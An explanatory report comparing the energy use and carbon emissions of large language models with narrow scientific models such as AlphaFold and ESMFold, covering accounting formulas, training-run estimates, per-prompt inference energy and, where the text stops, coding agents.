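# The energy and environmental cost of AI: large language models compared with narrow scientific models such as protein structure prediction

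## What is being compared, and how an AI energy bill is added up

The environmental impact of an artificial intelligence (AI) system comes mainly from the electricity its computers use. Generating that electricity emits greenhouse gases, and data centres, the buildings that house the computers, often consume water for cooling. Making the chips also harms the environment. Public debate centres on large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which are trained on very large amounts of text and can do many different tasks.

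Critics of LLMs often contrast them with narrow scientific models, which developers train for a single scientific job. The usual example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. They argue that targeted AI must do far less environmental harm, because AlphaFold runs on a few GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that train and run most AI models) while LLMs need whole data centres. The journalist Karen Hao says in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* that AlphaFold needed only a "relatively modest number of computer chips" for its training.

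Even if the claim is true, it is hard to use, because the number of GPUs is only one part of an energy bill. The bill also depends on how long and how hard the chips run, how many people use the finished model, and what kind of power station supplies the building.

### What the two kinds of model do

An LLM is a neural network, which is a very long calculation whose constants, called parameters, often number in the hundreds of billions. It takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. It adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Each output token therefore requires another pass through the network (in many recent models, through part of it), so a long answer uses more energy than a short one. Since almost any office task can be expressed as text, the same model can translate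 a letter or repair a computer program.

Protein structure prediction is a much narrower job. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The model takes the sequence of amino acids and estimates the positions of the atoms. Most such models also need a multiple sequence alignment (MSA), a table of related proteins compiled by searching large databases before the neural network starts. The shape gives clues to what the protein does, which is why two British biologists worked so hard to determine one in the 1950s, as McDonough (2024) recounts.

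AlphaFold is now closer to a family of models than a single product. According to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, AlphaFold's database and prediction server remain open to the public, and outside groups have built their own versions and extensions. An energy figure for "AlphaFold" may refer to any of these.

The two kinds of model do different jobs, but their computing is similar enough for one accounting method to cover both. Developers train each version of a model once, and this computation sets its parameters. Every use after that requires inference, which means running the trained model to get an output.

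### The formula

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, put the whole bill into one line. In the terms used here, it reads:

**footprint = (training energy + number of uses × energy per use) × carbon intensity**

The part in brackets is an amount of electricity. A watt measures how fast a device uses energy, and a watt-hour (Wh) is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, so a 700-watt chip running at full power for an hour uses 700 Wh. A thousand watt-hours make a kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on household bills, and a million kWh make a gigawatt-hour (GWh). Carbon intensity is the amount of greenhouse gas the electricity supply emits per kWh. It is usually measured in grams of CO2 equivalent, which converts methane and other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.

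Training uses energy once, while the energy used for inference grows with every use. Patterson and colleagues cite industry estimates from 2019 that inference made up 80 to 90% of machine-learning computing, and they point out that a model that takes more energy to train can therefore use less in total. Suppose training takes 10 units of energy and inference takes 90. A new version that doubles the training energy but cuts inference energy by a fifth needs 20 + 72 = 92 units instead of 100.

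Three of the formula's simplifications matter for comparing models. It leaves out the manufacture and disposal of the hardware. It applies a single carbon intensity to everything, but a company may train a model in one country and run it in another, in which case each term needs its own value. It also doesn't specify whether "training energy" means the final run alone or all the runs that led up to it. *Green Algorithms* (Lannelongue, Grealey and Inouye, 2021) deals with this last problem by multiplying the energy of one run by the number of times researchers repeat it in practice, which can be hundreds when they tune a machine-learning model. A published figure that omits those runs may be correct for the final model but far below the energy the whole project used.

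### Estimating energy without a meter

Few developers publish meter readings. Outsiders therefore estimate the energy from the hardware:

**energy = number of chips × power per chip × hours × utilisation × PUE**

Energy estimates usually use the manufacturer's power rating for each chip, which technically describes the heat that the cooling system has to remove but is a fair approximation of the power the chip draws. Patterson and colleagues report that P100 GPUs rated at 300 watts averaged between 271 and 296 watts in training, including each chip's share of the surrounding system. One generation of Google's TPU, a chip that does the same work as a GPU, was rated at 280 watts and averaged about 228.

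Utilisation is the share of the chip's capacity that the job uses. It is often the least reliable number in the estimate, because outsiders rarely know it and many assume 100%. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total electricity a data centre uses divided by the part that reaches its computers. At a PUE of 1.5, each kWh used by the computers requires another 0.5 kWh for cooling and other overhead. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) gives an average PUE of about 1.56 for data centres, and *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1.09 for Google's own. Lannelongue and colleagues warn that operators calculate PUE inconsistently, with some quoting a yearly average and others the figure for a winter's day, when the machines need little cooling.

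A low PUE does not guarantee a small carbon footprint, because emissions equal energy use multiplied by the carbon intensity of the electricity. In 2021 the European weather centre was planning to move its supercomputer from Reading to a data centre in Bologna, with a PUE of 1.27 instead of 1.45. Lannelongue and colleagues calculated that the move would raise emissions by about a sixth, because Italian electricity was a third more carbon-intensive than British.

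*How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?* (Bouza, Bugeau and Lannelongue, 2023) compared seven energy-estimation tools against a wattmeter, which measures what the whole machine draws. In one test, a small image-cleaning network was trained for about two hours on a machine with eight GPUs, and the wattmeter recorded 2.10 kWh. A calculator that assumes every GPU runs at full power gave 4.80 kWh, and a tool that counts only one GPU gave 0.5 kWh. The other five gave roughly 1.1 to 1.7 kWh, all too low. So when estimates of this kind for two models differ by a factor of two, the method alone may explain the difference, but a hundredfold difference would be much harder to explain that way.

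### A worked example

Take an invented model. Its developers train it on 100 GPUs for 500 hours. Each GPU has a rating of 700 watts, about that of Nvidia's widely used H100, and runs at 80% utilisation in a data centre with a PUE of 1.5. Each GPU then accounts for 700 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 840 watts, and training takes:

840 watts × 100 GPUs × 500 hours = 42,000,000 Wh, or 42,000 kWh

If each request occupies one GPU for one minute, it uses 840 ÷ 60 = 14 Wh. (Real services often handle many requests on the same chip at once, which divides the chip's energy among them.) A million requests add 14,000 kWh for inference, bringing the total to 56,000 kWh. At a carbon intensity of 400 grams per kWh, close to the 429 that Patterson and colleagues give for the United States in 2020, the footprint is 22.4 tonnes of CO2 equivalent.

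Training takes most of the energy here only because the model has had few users. At three million uses, training and inference take equal amounts, and at a hundred million, inference takes about 97% of the total. The number of uses is therefore needed to determine which takes more.

### What the figure includes

The 14 Wh in the example covers the GPU and the building's overhead, but not the processor, memory and fans in the same server. A server with a single GPU typically draws 1.5 to 2.5 times as much power as the GPU alone, according to *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026). If it drew twice as much, the same use of the model would take 28 Wh. Both figures would be correct, because they differ only in system boundary, the list of things an energy figure includes.

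Elsworth and colleagues at Google measured how the choice of boundary changes the energy figure for a real service, the Gemini assistant. Their wider boundary includes the active AI chips, the processors and memory beside them, the idle machines kept ready for surges in demand, and the data centre's overhead. It excludes training, outside networks and the user's own device. A typical text request used 2.4 times as much energy on this measure as on a narrower one like those in earlier benchmarks. The boundary accounts for a factor of about 1.7. The rest arises because the narrower measure covered only the most efficient tenth of data centres, as a well-run benchmark in effect does.

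Most published figures fall between these two. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 132 estimates of the energy of AI inference, most of them for LLMs. Of these, 127 include the AI chips, 112 the rest of the server and 94 the data centre's overhead. Only one fully includes idle machines. None of the estimates for a single task includes embodied emissions, which come from making the chips, servers and buildings. A GPU-only figure for a protein structure also omits the database search that builds the MSA if, as is common, that search runs on ordinary processors.

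According to Bahi, a second source of disagreement is the unit of work. One "use" of an LLM may be a two-line answer, a summary of a long report, or a task for an agent, an LLM that works through many steps and repeatedly calls itself and other tools. The work needed to predict one protein structure varies less, though a long protein takes more computing than a short one. Any ratio between "a prompt" and "a structure" therefore depends on which prompt and which structure are being compared.

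### Four meanings of "cheaper"

Even with perfect meters and an agreed boundary, a claim that one model uses less energy than another could refer to any of four quantities: energy per use, the energy to train the model (the training term alone), total energy (everything inside the brackets of the formula), or total energy divided by some measure of the model's benefit.

These can rank the same two models in opposite orders. The table compares two invented models, neither of which represents a real system. Model A is the one from the worked example. Model B takes a hundred times as much energy to train, needs a tenth as much per use and has a thousand times as many uses.

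| Way of counting | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Per use (inference only) | 14 Wh | 1.4 Wh |
| Per trained model | 42,000 kWh | 4,200,000 kWh |
| Number of uses | 1 million | 1 billion |
| In total | 56,000 kWh | 5,600,000 kWh |
| Total spread over all uses | 56 Wh | 5.6 Wh |

Model B uses a tenth as much energy per use as model A, and this still holds when each use includes its share of the training energy. However, model A uses a hundredth as much energy in total. Energy per use is the relevant comparison for a person choosing which model to use, while a grid operator needs to compare the totals.

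Per unit of benefit, A comes out ahead if one of its outputs is worth more than ten of B's, but that is a judgement somebody has to make, and the table cannot settle it. On the evidence so far, the obvious measure of AlphaFold's benefit, the number of laboratory experiments its predictions make unnecessary, would miss most of the help it gives. *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), describes a study of what happened after AlphaFold2 came out. Scientists kept depositing experimental structures in the public archive at the same rate as before, and they used the predictions as starting points for interpreting their laboratory data. Benefit is even harder to measure for LLMs, because their uses range from debugging software to idle conversation and have no common unit.

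## Energy used to train the models

Training AlphaFold takes far less energy than training a leading LLM. The final training run of AlphaFold 2 took about 9 megawatt-hours (MWh), or 9,000 kWh. Estimates for Grok 4, an LLM that xAI released in 2025, run to about 310,000 MWh. But AlphaFold 2 took unusually little energy to train even for a protein model, and the gap is much smaller when each model's training energy is divided by the number of times it is used.

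### AlphaFold 2 and the 100-tonne figure

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that the model was trained on 128 cores of Google's third-generation TPU, or 64 chips with two cores each. The first stage of training took about a week, and a second stage on longer stretches of protein took about four more days. Karen Hao's description of the number of chips as modest is therefore fair.

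The paper contains no energy figure, so this estimate uses the formula for calculating energy without a meter. Google rates this chip at 450 watts. Over 264 hours, 64 such chips use 7,600 kWh, and a PUE of 1.1 raises that to about 8.4 MWh. Leaving out the ordinary processors in the same machines makes the estimate lower, while assuming that the TPUs ran at full power makes it higher.

The usual carbon figure for the same run is 3.92 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. The newsletter Readvance credits it to *Environmental Impacts of Machine Learning Applications in Protein Science* (Lannelongue and Inouye, 2023), a review by two of the three developers of Green Algorithms. At the 2020 US average of 429 grams per kWh, 3.92 tonnes corresponds to 9.1 MWh, so the two estimates agree well.

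Lannelongue and Inouye give a much larger figure in the abstract of the same review, where they write that models "such as AlphaFold and ESMFold" can have footprints of over 100 tonnes "in some cases". *Environmentally sustainable computing*, a post on Blopig, the Oxford Protein Informatics Group's blog, gives 3.92 tonnes for AlphaFold 2 and 106.29 for ESMFold, a structure predictor that Meta released in 2022. The post was written after its author helped organise a lecture by Lannelongue. The 100-tonne figure therefore almost certainly belongs to ESMFold alone, and AlphaFold 2's final run emitted about a twenty-seventh as much.

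*Considerations on the environmental impact of AI in science* (Albornoz and Norori, 2025), a paper for the International Science Council, gives a footprint of "over 100 tonnes" for AlphaFold and ESMFold together and drops the qualifier "in some cases". That figure is more than twenty times the published estimate for AlphaFold.

### Large language models, from GPT-3 to Grok 4

The LLM figures are less certain because most come from people outside the companies that trained the models. The best-known figure is for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI trained in 2020. Sources agree that training used 1,287 MWh of electricity, but give either 552 or 502 tonnes of CO2. The larger number is 1,287 MWh multiplied by 429 grams per kWh, the US average that Patterson and colleagues use. The smaller one, which Blopig takes from a study by Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, corresponds to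 390 grams per kWh. Both CO2 figures are based on the same energy estimate, so their similarity doesn't confirm it.

The usual figure for training GPT-4, released in 2023, is about 50 GWh (50,000 MWh). The blogger Andy Masley, in *Training AI models doesn't emit that much*, traces the higher estimates to an analysis by Kasper Groes Albin Ludvigsen. Ludvigsen used leaked specifications of 25,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs running for 90 to 100 days to estimate 51 to 62 GWh. At 400 watts each, the GPUs alone would use about 23 GWh, and the rest of the servers and the building's overhead could plausibly double that or a little more, which is consistent with his estimate. The emissions are less certain. Ludvigsen estimates 12,456 to 14,994 tonnes, while the Stanford AI Index gives 5,184. Masley attributes most of the difference to assumptions about the electricity supply.

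Masley argues that training emits little compared with making other popular products. He deliberately uses the high estimate for GPT-4 so that his argument doesn't depend on a favourable one.

Grok 4 is the largest training run with a reasonably good public estimate. Masley cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that the run used 310 GWh of energy and emitted about 154,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases. xAI trained the model on 200,000 GPUs, powered largely by mobile gas turbines. The same run would have emitted about 115,000 tonnes on the average US grid and about 62,000 tonnes on California's.

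Estimates of the energy used to train the leading models of 2026 are mostly guesswork, and they differ widely. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the models that developers share on the website Hugging Face, notes that the training energy of many of the most influential closed models remains undisclosed. Masley estimates that training a current frontier model emits 40,000 to 120,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, assuming that Grok 4 was an extreme case. Projecting from Grok 4 gives a higher figure. The cost of frontier training runs has grown about 2.4-fold a year, and if energy kept pace, a run one year after Grok 4 would use around 740 GWh and emit some 270,000 tonnes on the average US grid. Energy probably grows more slowly than that, because each year's chips do about 40% more work per unit of electricity.

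*Hugging Carbon* estimates that training the mainstream open models on Hugging Face emitted between 10,000 and 100,000 tonnes in total. If Epoch's estimate is right, training Grok 4 alone exceeded the top of that range.

### Why the gap is so large

For an LLM, the amount of computing depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from. Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor*, use the standard approximation:

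**training operations = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens**

The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The network does about two to make its prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Noor is a family of four Arabic LLMs, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and its developers trained each on 150 billion tokens. For the largest, the formula gives about 1.2 × 10²² operations. Training it took an estimated 33,000 hours of A100 time and 22.9 MWh.

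AlphaFold 2 had far less training data. Laboratories had determined the structures of only around 100,000 unique proteins. Jumper and colleagues trained the model until its accuracy stopped improving, after about 10 million samples of 256 amino acids each. These samples contained 2.6 billion amino acids, many of them repeated, compared with Noor's 150 billion tokens. The model is also small, with roughly 93 million parameters.

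AlphaFold's training used a lot of energy per amino acid. Its first week used about 5.3 MWh by the method above, or 0.002 Wh per amino acid. Noor's largest model used 0.00015 Wh per token, less than a tenth as much, despite having about 140 times as many parameters. AlphaFold needs more because it processes every pair of amino acids, over 65,000 pairs in a stretch of 256, as well as the rows of the MSA. Its total training energy was still low because the shortage of data let the run end after 11 days on 64 chips, or about 700 chip-days. GPT-4's training took some 2.4 million chip-days, which accounts for most of the difference in energy.

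Using more electricity to train AlphaFold 3 for longer would not have helped much either. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, found that some of the model's abilities peaked early in training and then declined. They suspect overfitting, in which a model memorises a limited set of examples instead of learning general rules.

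### Newer protein models and the narrowing gap

One way around the shortage of structures is to train on other models' predictions. AlphaFold 3, which also handles DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules, was trained partly on structures that an earlier AlphaFold had predicted. Boltz-2 was built to predict how tightly a drug molecule binds to a protein. Its training data include predictions from AlphaFold 2 and from Boltz-1, the earlier version of Boltz-2, as well as simulations of moving proteins (Passaro, Corso and colleagues, *Boltz-2*, 2025).

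AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 probably took more energy to train than AlphaFold 2. Abramson and colleagues trained AlphaFold 3 in batches of 256 samples, compared with 128 for AlphaFold 2, and on stretches of up to 768 tokens (mostly amino acids) instead of 384. Passaro and colleagues trained Boltz-2 on stretches of the same maximum length, and for more iterations than Boltz-1. Neither paper's main text gives a chip count or a running time, so any figure in MWh would be a guess.

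Protein language models instead learn from sequences alone, by predicting hidden amino acids. Biologists know billions of sequences, so data does not limit these models, and developers can scale them up as LLM developers do. Latent Space, a podcast, describes the ESM series, which includes ESMFold, as a bet on this scaling. ESM-2, the language model inside ESMFold, has 15 billion parameters and learned from 250 million sequences, according to tienmphan's *ESMFold*. Training takes more energy, but prediction takes less work because ESMFold needs no MSA and so avoids the database search for each protein.

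In 2026 Biohub, the research institute that Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg founded, released ESMFold2, which uses a newer language model called ESMC. The largest ESMC has 6 billion parameters, fewer than ESM-2, but it was trained on 2.8 billion sequences, about eleven times as many. Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian* reports that ESMFold2 predicted 50% of a set of antibody complexes acceptably from a single sequence, while AlphaFold 3 predicted 47% with an MSA.

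The formula for LLMs gives a rough estimate of ESMC's training energy. If sequences average 300 amino acids and the model reads each one once, training takes 840 billion tokens and 3 × 10²² operations, or about 60 MWh at Noor's energy per operation. This is a lower bound, because these models may read their data many times. The same calculation for ESM-2 gives only 13 MWh, whereas its emissions of 106 tonnes imply about 250 MWh at the US average carbon intensity. If the estimate for ESMC is too low by the same factor of 19, the true figure is near 1,100 MWh, not far below GPT-3's. Newer chips would reduce it.

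In the table, (d) marks a figure the developers disclosed, (e) an estimate by outsiders, and (c) a figure calculated for this comparison. A dash means there is no figure reliable enough to use.

| Model | Hardware and duration | Energy (MWh) | Emissions (tonnes CO2e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, final run | 64 TPUs, 11 days (d) | 8 to 9 (c) | 3.92 (e) |
| ESMFold | – | 250 (c) | 106 (e) |
| AlphaFold 3, Boltz-2 | – | – | – |
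| ESMC, 6 billion parameters | – | 60 to 1,100 (c) | 25 to 470 (c) |
| Noor, four LLMs | 60,100 A100-hours (d) | 41.6 (d) | 23.8 (d) |
| BLOOM | – | 440 (c) | 24.7 (d) |
| GPT-3 | – | 1,287 (e) | 502 to 552 (e) |
| LLaMA, all development | 2,048 A100s, about 5 months (d) | 2,638 (d) | 1,015 (d) |
| GPT-4 | 25,000 A100s, 90 to 100 days (e) | 50,000 to 62,000 (e) | 5,200 to 15,000 (e) |
| Grok 4 | 200,000 GPUs (e) | 310,000 (e) | 154,000 (e) |

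The last two columns can rank models differently because the carbon intensity of electricity varies. Training BLOOM, an open LLM with 176 billion parameters, probably used more electricity than training ESMFold but produced much lower emissions. *Position* (2026), which compiles training emissions for well-known models, lists 24.7 tonnes for BLOOM at the low end, under a quarter of ESMFold's total. BLOOM's developers trained it in France, where nuclear power keeps carbon intensity at about 56 grams per kWh. At that rate, 24.7 tonnes corresponds to about 440 MWh.

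### What a final-run figure leaves out

Most of these numbers cover only the training run that produced the finished model, which is the usual practice according to *A Full Accounting of Models' GPU Use*, a 2026 news item on a study of this problem. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper on the LLM family that Meta released that year, is an exception. It estimates energy use for the whole development period and converts it to carbon emissions using the US average, regardless of the data centre's actual electricity supply.

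Noor's developers gave the most detailed breakdown of the energy used outside the main training. Their project used 59.1 MWh, of which the main training of the four models took 41.6 MWh. The remaining 30% or so went to small experimental models and the filtering of web text (13 MWh together), storing and moving data (3.5 MWh), and the researchers' own computers (about 1 MWh). The total excludes hardware manufacture and any later use of the models.

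Carbon emissions totalled 36.5 tonnes, of which the main training caused 65%. Experiments and data processing used 22% of the electricity but caused only 4% of the emissions, mostly because the experiments ran on a supercomputer in Luxembourg with very low-carbon electricity. Data storage used 6% of the electricity but caused 12% of the emissions, because the data was stored in Bahrain, where electricity is more carbon-intensive. Flights between Paris and Abu Dhabi caused another 18%. Lakim and colleagues calculate that doing all the computing in France would have cut the total to 14.9 tonnes.

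An overhead of 30 per cent is low by the standards of leading developers. Masley cites an Epoch AI estimate that total development takes between 1.2 and 4 times the computing of the final run, with a median of 2.2, compared with Noor's 1.4. Applying the median to GPT-4's 50 GWh gives 110 GWh for total development.

AlphaFold 2 also required training runs besides the final one. Jumper and colleagues first trained an initial model and used it to predict 355,993 structures. They then trained the final model from scratch on a mixture of those predictions and laboratory structures. The method therefore needs at least two runs, or roughly 8 tonnes. The team also made five versions of the final model. The total would be about 24 tonnes if the initial model and all five versions each took the full 11 days, but lower if the versions shared their early stages. The 355,993 predictions, at about a minute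 each on a 300-watt GPU, add nearly 2 MWh. These figures exclude the designs that the team tried and rejected.

Even 24 tonnes is under a twentieth of the emissions from GPT-3's final training run, so these omissions don't change the ranking. Counting the laboratory work behind AlphaFold's training data might change it. Determining one structure takes months to years, Jumper and colleagues write, and AlphaFold learned from decades of such work. No published footprint for the model includes it. If determining each of the 100,000 structures had emitted one tonne of CO2, the total would be 100,000 tonnes, close to that of a frontier LLM training run. One tonne is only an assumption, but it may not be too high, since Blopig cites an estimate of 65 tonnes per publication at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory.

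It is still reasonable to leave out the laboratory work, because biologists determined those structures for their own research and would have done so without AlphaFold. LLM footprints likewise exclude the energy people used to write the books and web pages in the training data, so counting the energy used to produce AlphaFold's data but not GPT-4's would be unfair. However, AlphaFold's small training run depended on a very large amount of earlier laboratory work, and researchers in a field without an equivalent archive could not expect to train a model with so little energy.

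### Training energy per use

Dividing AlphaFold 2's 3.92 tonnes of training CO2 by the roughly 200 million structures in its public database gives 0.02 grams per structure, or about 0.05 Wh. If GPT-4 served one billion prompts a day for a year, its 50 GWh of training energy would come to 0.14 Wh per prompt. The table also includes ESMFold, using the 617 million structures that its developers predicted in two weeks, and Grok 4, assuming the same traffic as GPT-4.

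| Model | Training energy (MWh) | Uses | Training energy per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 9 | 200 million | 0.05 Wh |
| GPT-4 | 50,000 | 365 billion (assumed) | 0.14 Wh |
| ESMFold | 250 | 617 million | 0.4 Wh |
| Grok 4 | 310,000 | 365 billion (assumed) | 0.85 Wh |

Training GPT-4 took over 5,000 times as much energy as training AlphaFold 2. When training energy is divided by the number of times each model is used, GPT-4's figure is about three times AlphaFold 2's, and ESMFold's is higher than GPT-4's.

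These shares are only as accurate as the estimated number of uses. Most structures in the AlphaFold database came from bulk prediction, and people may never look at many of them. If scientists consulted one in a hundred, the training energy per consulted structure would be about 5 Wh, far above GPT-4's share per prompt. GPT-4's share could also be too low, because developers often replace a model within months. Half a year of service at the same traffic would double it to 0.27 Wh. Grok 4 almost certainly handled fewer prompts than the table assumes, which would raise its share.

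Masley instead divides a high estimate of GPT-4's training emissions, 15,000 tonnes of CO2, by 100 to 200 million weekly users. The result is 75 to 150 grams per person, about as much as manufacturing one compact disc emits. This average helps individuals judge their own share, but it doesn't change the total emissions.

Either kind of average can also mislead someone deciding whether to send one more prompt or predict one more structure. The model has already been trained, so an extra use adds only the energy for inference, except to the extent that demand encourages developers to train the next model.

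## Energy used to answer one request to a language model

A chatbot uses about 0.3 Wh of electricity to write a short answer, enough to run a ten-watt light bulb for two minutes. One prompt to a coding agent can use several hundred times as much, mainly because the model writes and rereads much more text before it finishes. Neither figure includes the energy used for training.

### From prompt to answer

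An LLM handles a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes all the tokens of the prompt together. For each token it computes a set of numbers, known as keys and values, and stores them in the KV cache for use in processing later tokens. In the second phase, decoding, the model writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token it reads the whole cache, then adds that token's keys and values to it. The cache grows with the answer, so later tokens need more work than earlier ones.

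Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, put the process into a formula. Written for a whole request, it is:

**energy = a × new input tokens + b × output tokens × (all input tokens + half the output tokens) + c × output tokens**

The first term covers prefill. The second covers re-reading, because each output token needs a pass over the input and the answer so far, which averages half the answer's final length. The third covers the work per token that does not depend on length. The constants a, b and c depend on the model's size and design. The formula fitted measurements of 13 open LLMs on Nvidia H100 GPUs with an average error of 12%.

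For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, the formula gives 138 joules for a 5,000-token prompt and a 247-token answer (a watt-hour is 3,600 joules). Prefill uses 89 joules, re-reading uses 43, and everything else uses 6. Prefill uses most of the energy when the prompt is long and the answer is short. In an ordinary chat exchange, with a short prompt and a longer answer, decoding uses most of it.

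Answer length matters most for reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they reply. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured the power drawn by a whole server while Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, solved competition mathematics problems. With reasoning on, the model wrote about 10,500 tokens per problem instead of 6,000 and used 75% more energy, so the energy per token hardly changed.

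That result does not fit the formula well. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues calculate that when one small model writes answers 5.8 times longer, it should use 25 times the energy, because the energy for re-reading earlier text accumulates. Luo and colleagues found no such rise between answers of 1,800 and 10,500 tokens. They ran one request at a time, so the server's fixed power draw probably used far more energy than reading the cache. Re-reading becomes hard to ignore when the context reaches a hundred thousand tokens, as it does for agents.

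### Sharing the chip

To write a token, a GPU has to fetch the model's parameters from its memory. One fetch can serve many users at once, so commercial services process requests in groups, a technique called batching. Luo and colleagues measured the effect on the same server, which has two GPUs:

| Load on the server | Tokens per second | Energy per token | A 300-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
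| One request at a time (mathematics) | 48 | 29.8 J | 2.5 Wh |
| 1 new request per second (chat) | 401 | 3.0 J | 0.25 Wh |
| 16 new requests per second (chat) | 1,494 | 0.9 J | 0.08 Wh |

The last column is the energy per token multiplied by 300. Between the two chat rows, power draw rose only from 1,185 to 1,375 watts while output nearly quadrupled. The same model on the same machine can therefore use thirty times more energy per answer when it has a single user. These figures cover the whole server but not the building's cooling. The GPUs accounted for 55 to 59% of the server's total.

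### Three figures for a chat prompt

Elsworth and colleagues at Google measured the power used by the machines that served the Gemini assistant in May 2025 and divided the energy by the number of prompts. The median text prompt used 0.24 Wh, of which the AI chips took 0.14 Wh, the processors and memory beside them 0.06 Wh, idle machines 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other overhead 0.02 Wh. It emitted 0.03 grams of CO2 equivalent, counting Google's purchases of clean power as a reduction. At the average carbon intensity of the grids that supply Google, 345 grams per kWh, the electricity alone would have emitted 0.08 grams. Cooling consumed 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops.

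Google calculated its median of 0.24 Wh per prompt by averaging the energy per prompt for each model behind Gemini, ranking the models by that average, and taking the average for the model that served the middle prompt. It did not rank individual prompts by energy. Elsworth and colleagues chose this method because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy and would distort a mean. The method is a sensible way to describe a typical prompt, but multiplying 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts would understate Google's total. Vahdat and Dean (2025) state in Google's announcement of the result, *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, that no independent third party has verified the data.

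In one sentence of a blog post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh of energy and about 0.3 millilitres of water (quoted in Willison, 2025). He gave no method. Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, welcomed having a number but pointed out how much the quote leaves out. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the figure includes idle machines or cooling, or whether "average" means the mean.

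Researchers at Microsoft worked from the hardware up. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, which the journal *Joule* published in 2026, start from a server with eight H100 GPUs and use:

**energy per query = PUE × server power × output tokens ÷ tokens per second**

The server can draw up to 10.2 kilowatts and typically draws about 70% of that. With a PUE of 1.2, a throughput of 2,300 tokens per second and an answer of 300 tokens, the formula gives 0.31 Wh. The throughput is back-calculated to match the median estimate by Oviedo and colleagues. They used benchmark speeds for three open models with more than 200 billion parameters and drew 10,000 random combinations of answer length, power and PUE. Their median was 0.31 Wh, with the middle half of the results between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. When they raised the median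 answer length from 300 tokens to 5,000, as with reasoning models, the median energy rose to 3.9 Wh, with the middle half between 2.2 and 7.1 Wh.

All the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI services, but others have reached similar results. Measurements of Llama 3.1 405B, one of the three models, gave 0.21 Wh for the GPUs alone. Epoch AI estimated about 0.3 Wh for GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

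The figures of 0.24, 0.34 and 0.31 Wh are close partly by chance, because they do not count the same things. The Microsoft figure leaves out idle machines. To estimate the energy of a whole fleet, Oviedo and colleagues multiply by 1.31 for spare capacity, uneven demand and networking, and arrive at 0.73 GWh for a billion ordinary queries, or 0.73 Wh each. This is more than twice the median because long answers raise the mean. About 0.3 Wh is a suitable estimate for a typical chat prompt, but a figure closer to 0.7 Wh per prompt is better for calculating totals.

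Training adds to the energy per request. Ostrovsky's Epoch AI guide, *What you need to know about AI energy use* (July 2026), gives about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. The earlier estimate for GPT-4 leads to a similar total. Training energy of 0.14 Wh per prompt, multiplied by 2.2 to account for development, adds about 0.3 Wh to the 0.3 Wh used for inference.

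### Why the older figure of 3 Wh was too high

For two years, the usual figure for a ChatGPT query was about 3 Wh, from an estimate Alex de Vries published in 2023. That estimate was based on the specifications of Nvidia's A100 chips, an assumed model size of 175 billion parameters, and assumptions about how much text people send and receive. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* gives a figure about one-tenth as large. It attributes the difference to more efficient models and chips since early 2023, and to token counts in the older estimate that were too high. Oviedo and colleagues add that the older estimate did not account for batching, in which chips process several requests together.

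Some estimates of energy per request are still too high because they ignore batching, the processing of several requests at once. The AI Energy Score, a public benchmark, runs models one request at a time so that the results are comparable, and reports 1.7 Wh per query for Llama 3.1 70B. Another group measured 0.08 Wh for the same model under more realistic conditions. Oviedo and colleagues conclude that estimates from unbatched tests are 4 to 20 times too high for large commercial services.

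The 3 Wh figure may have been more accurate when it was new. Elsworth and colleagues report that the median Gemini prompt used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier, mostly because Google changed the models. This implies that the median prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024. If so, 3 Wh was not an absurd guess for ChatGPT in 2023. People were still quoting it in 2025, when it was out of date.

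### Why agents use more

An agent turns one prompt into a series of requests. *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) describes this process in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The user types a message, and the model responds with a command to run or a file to open. Software on the user's computer does so and sends the result back to the model with the entire conversation so far. This cycle then repeats. In Couch's example, a three-word prompt to look around a project led to five or ten large requests. Instructions and descriptions of the available tools took up almost 20,000 tokens before he had typed anything.

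The service keeps the KV cache from the previous request and reloads it at each step, so the model skips most of the prefill. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for tokens it reads from the cache. But the model still has to read the cached keys and values for every token it writes.

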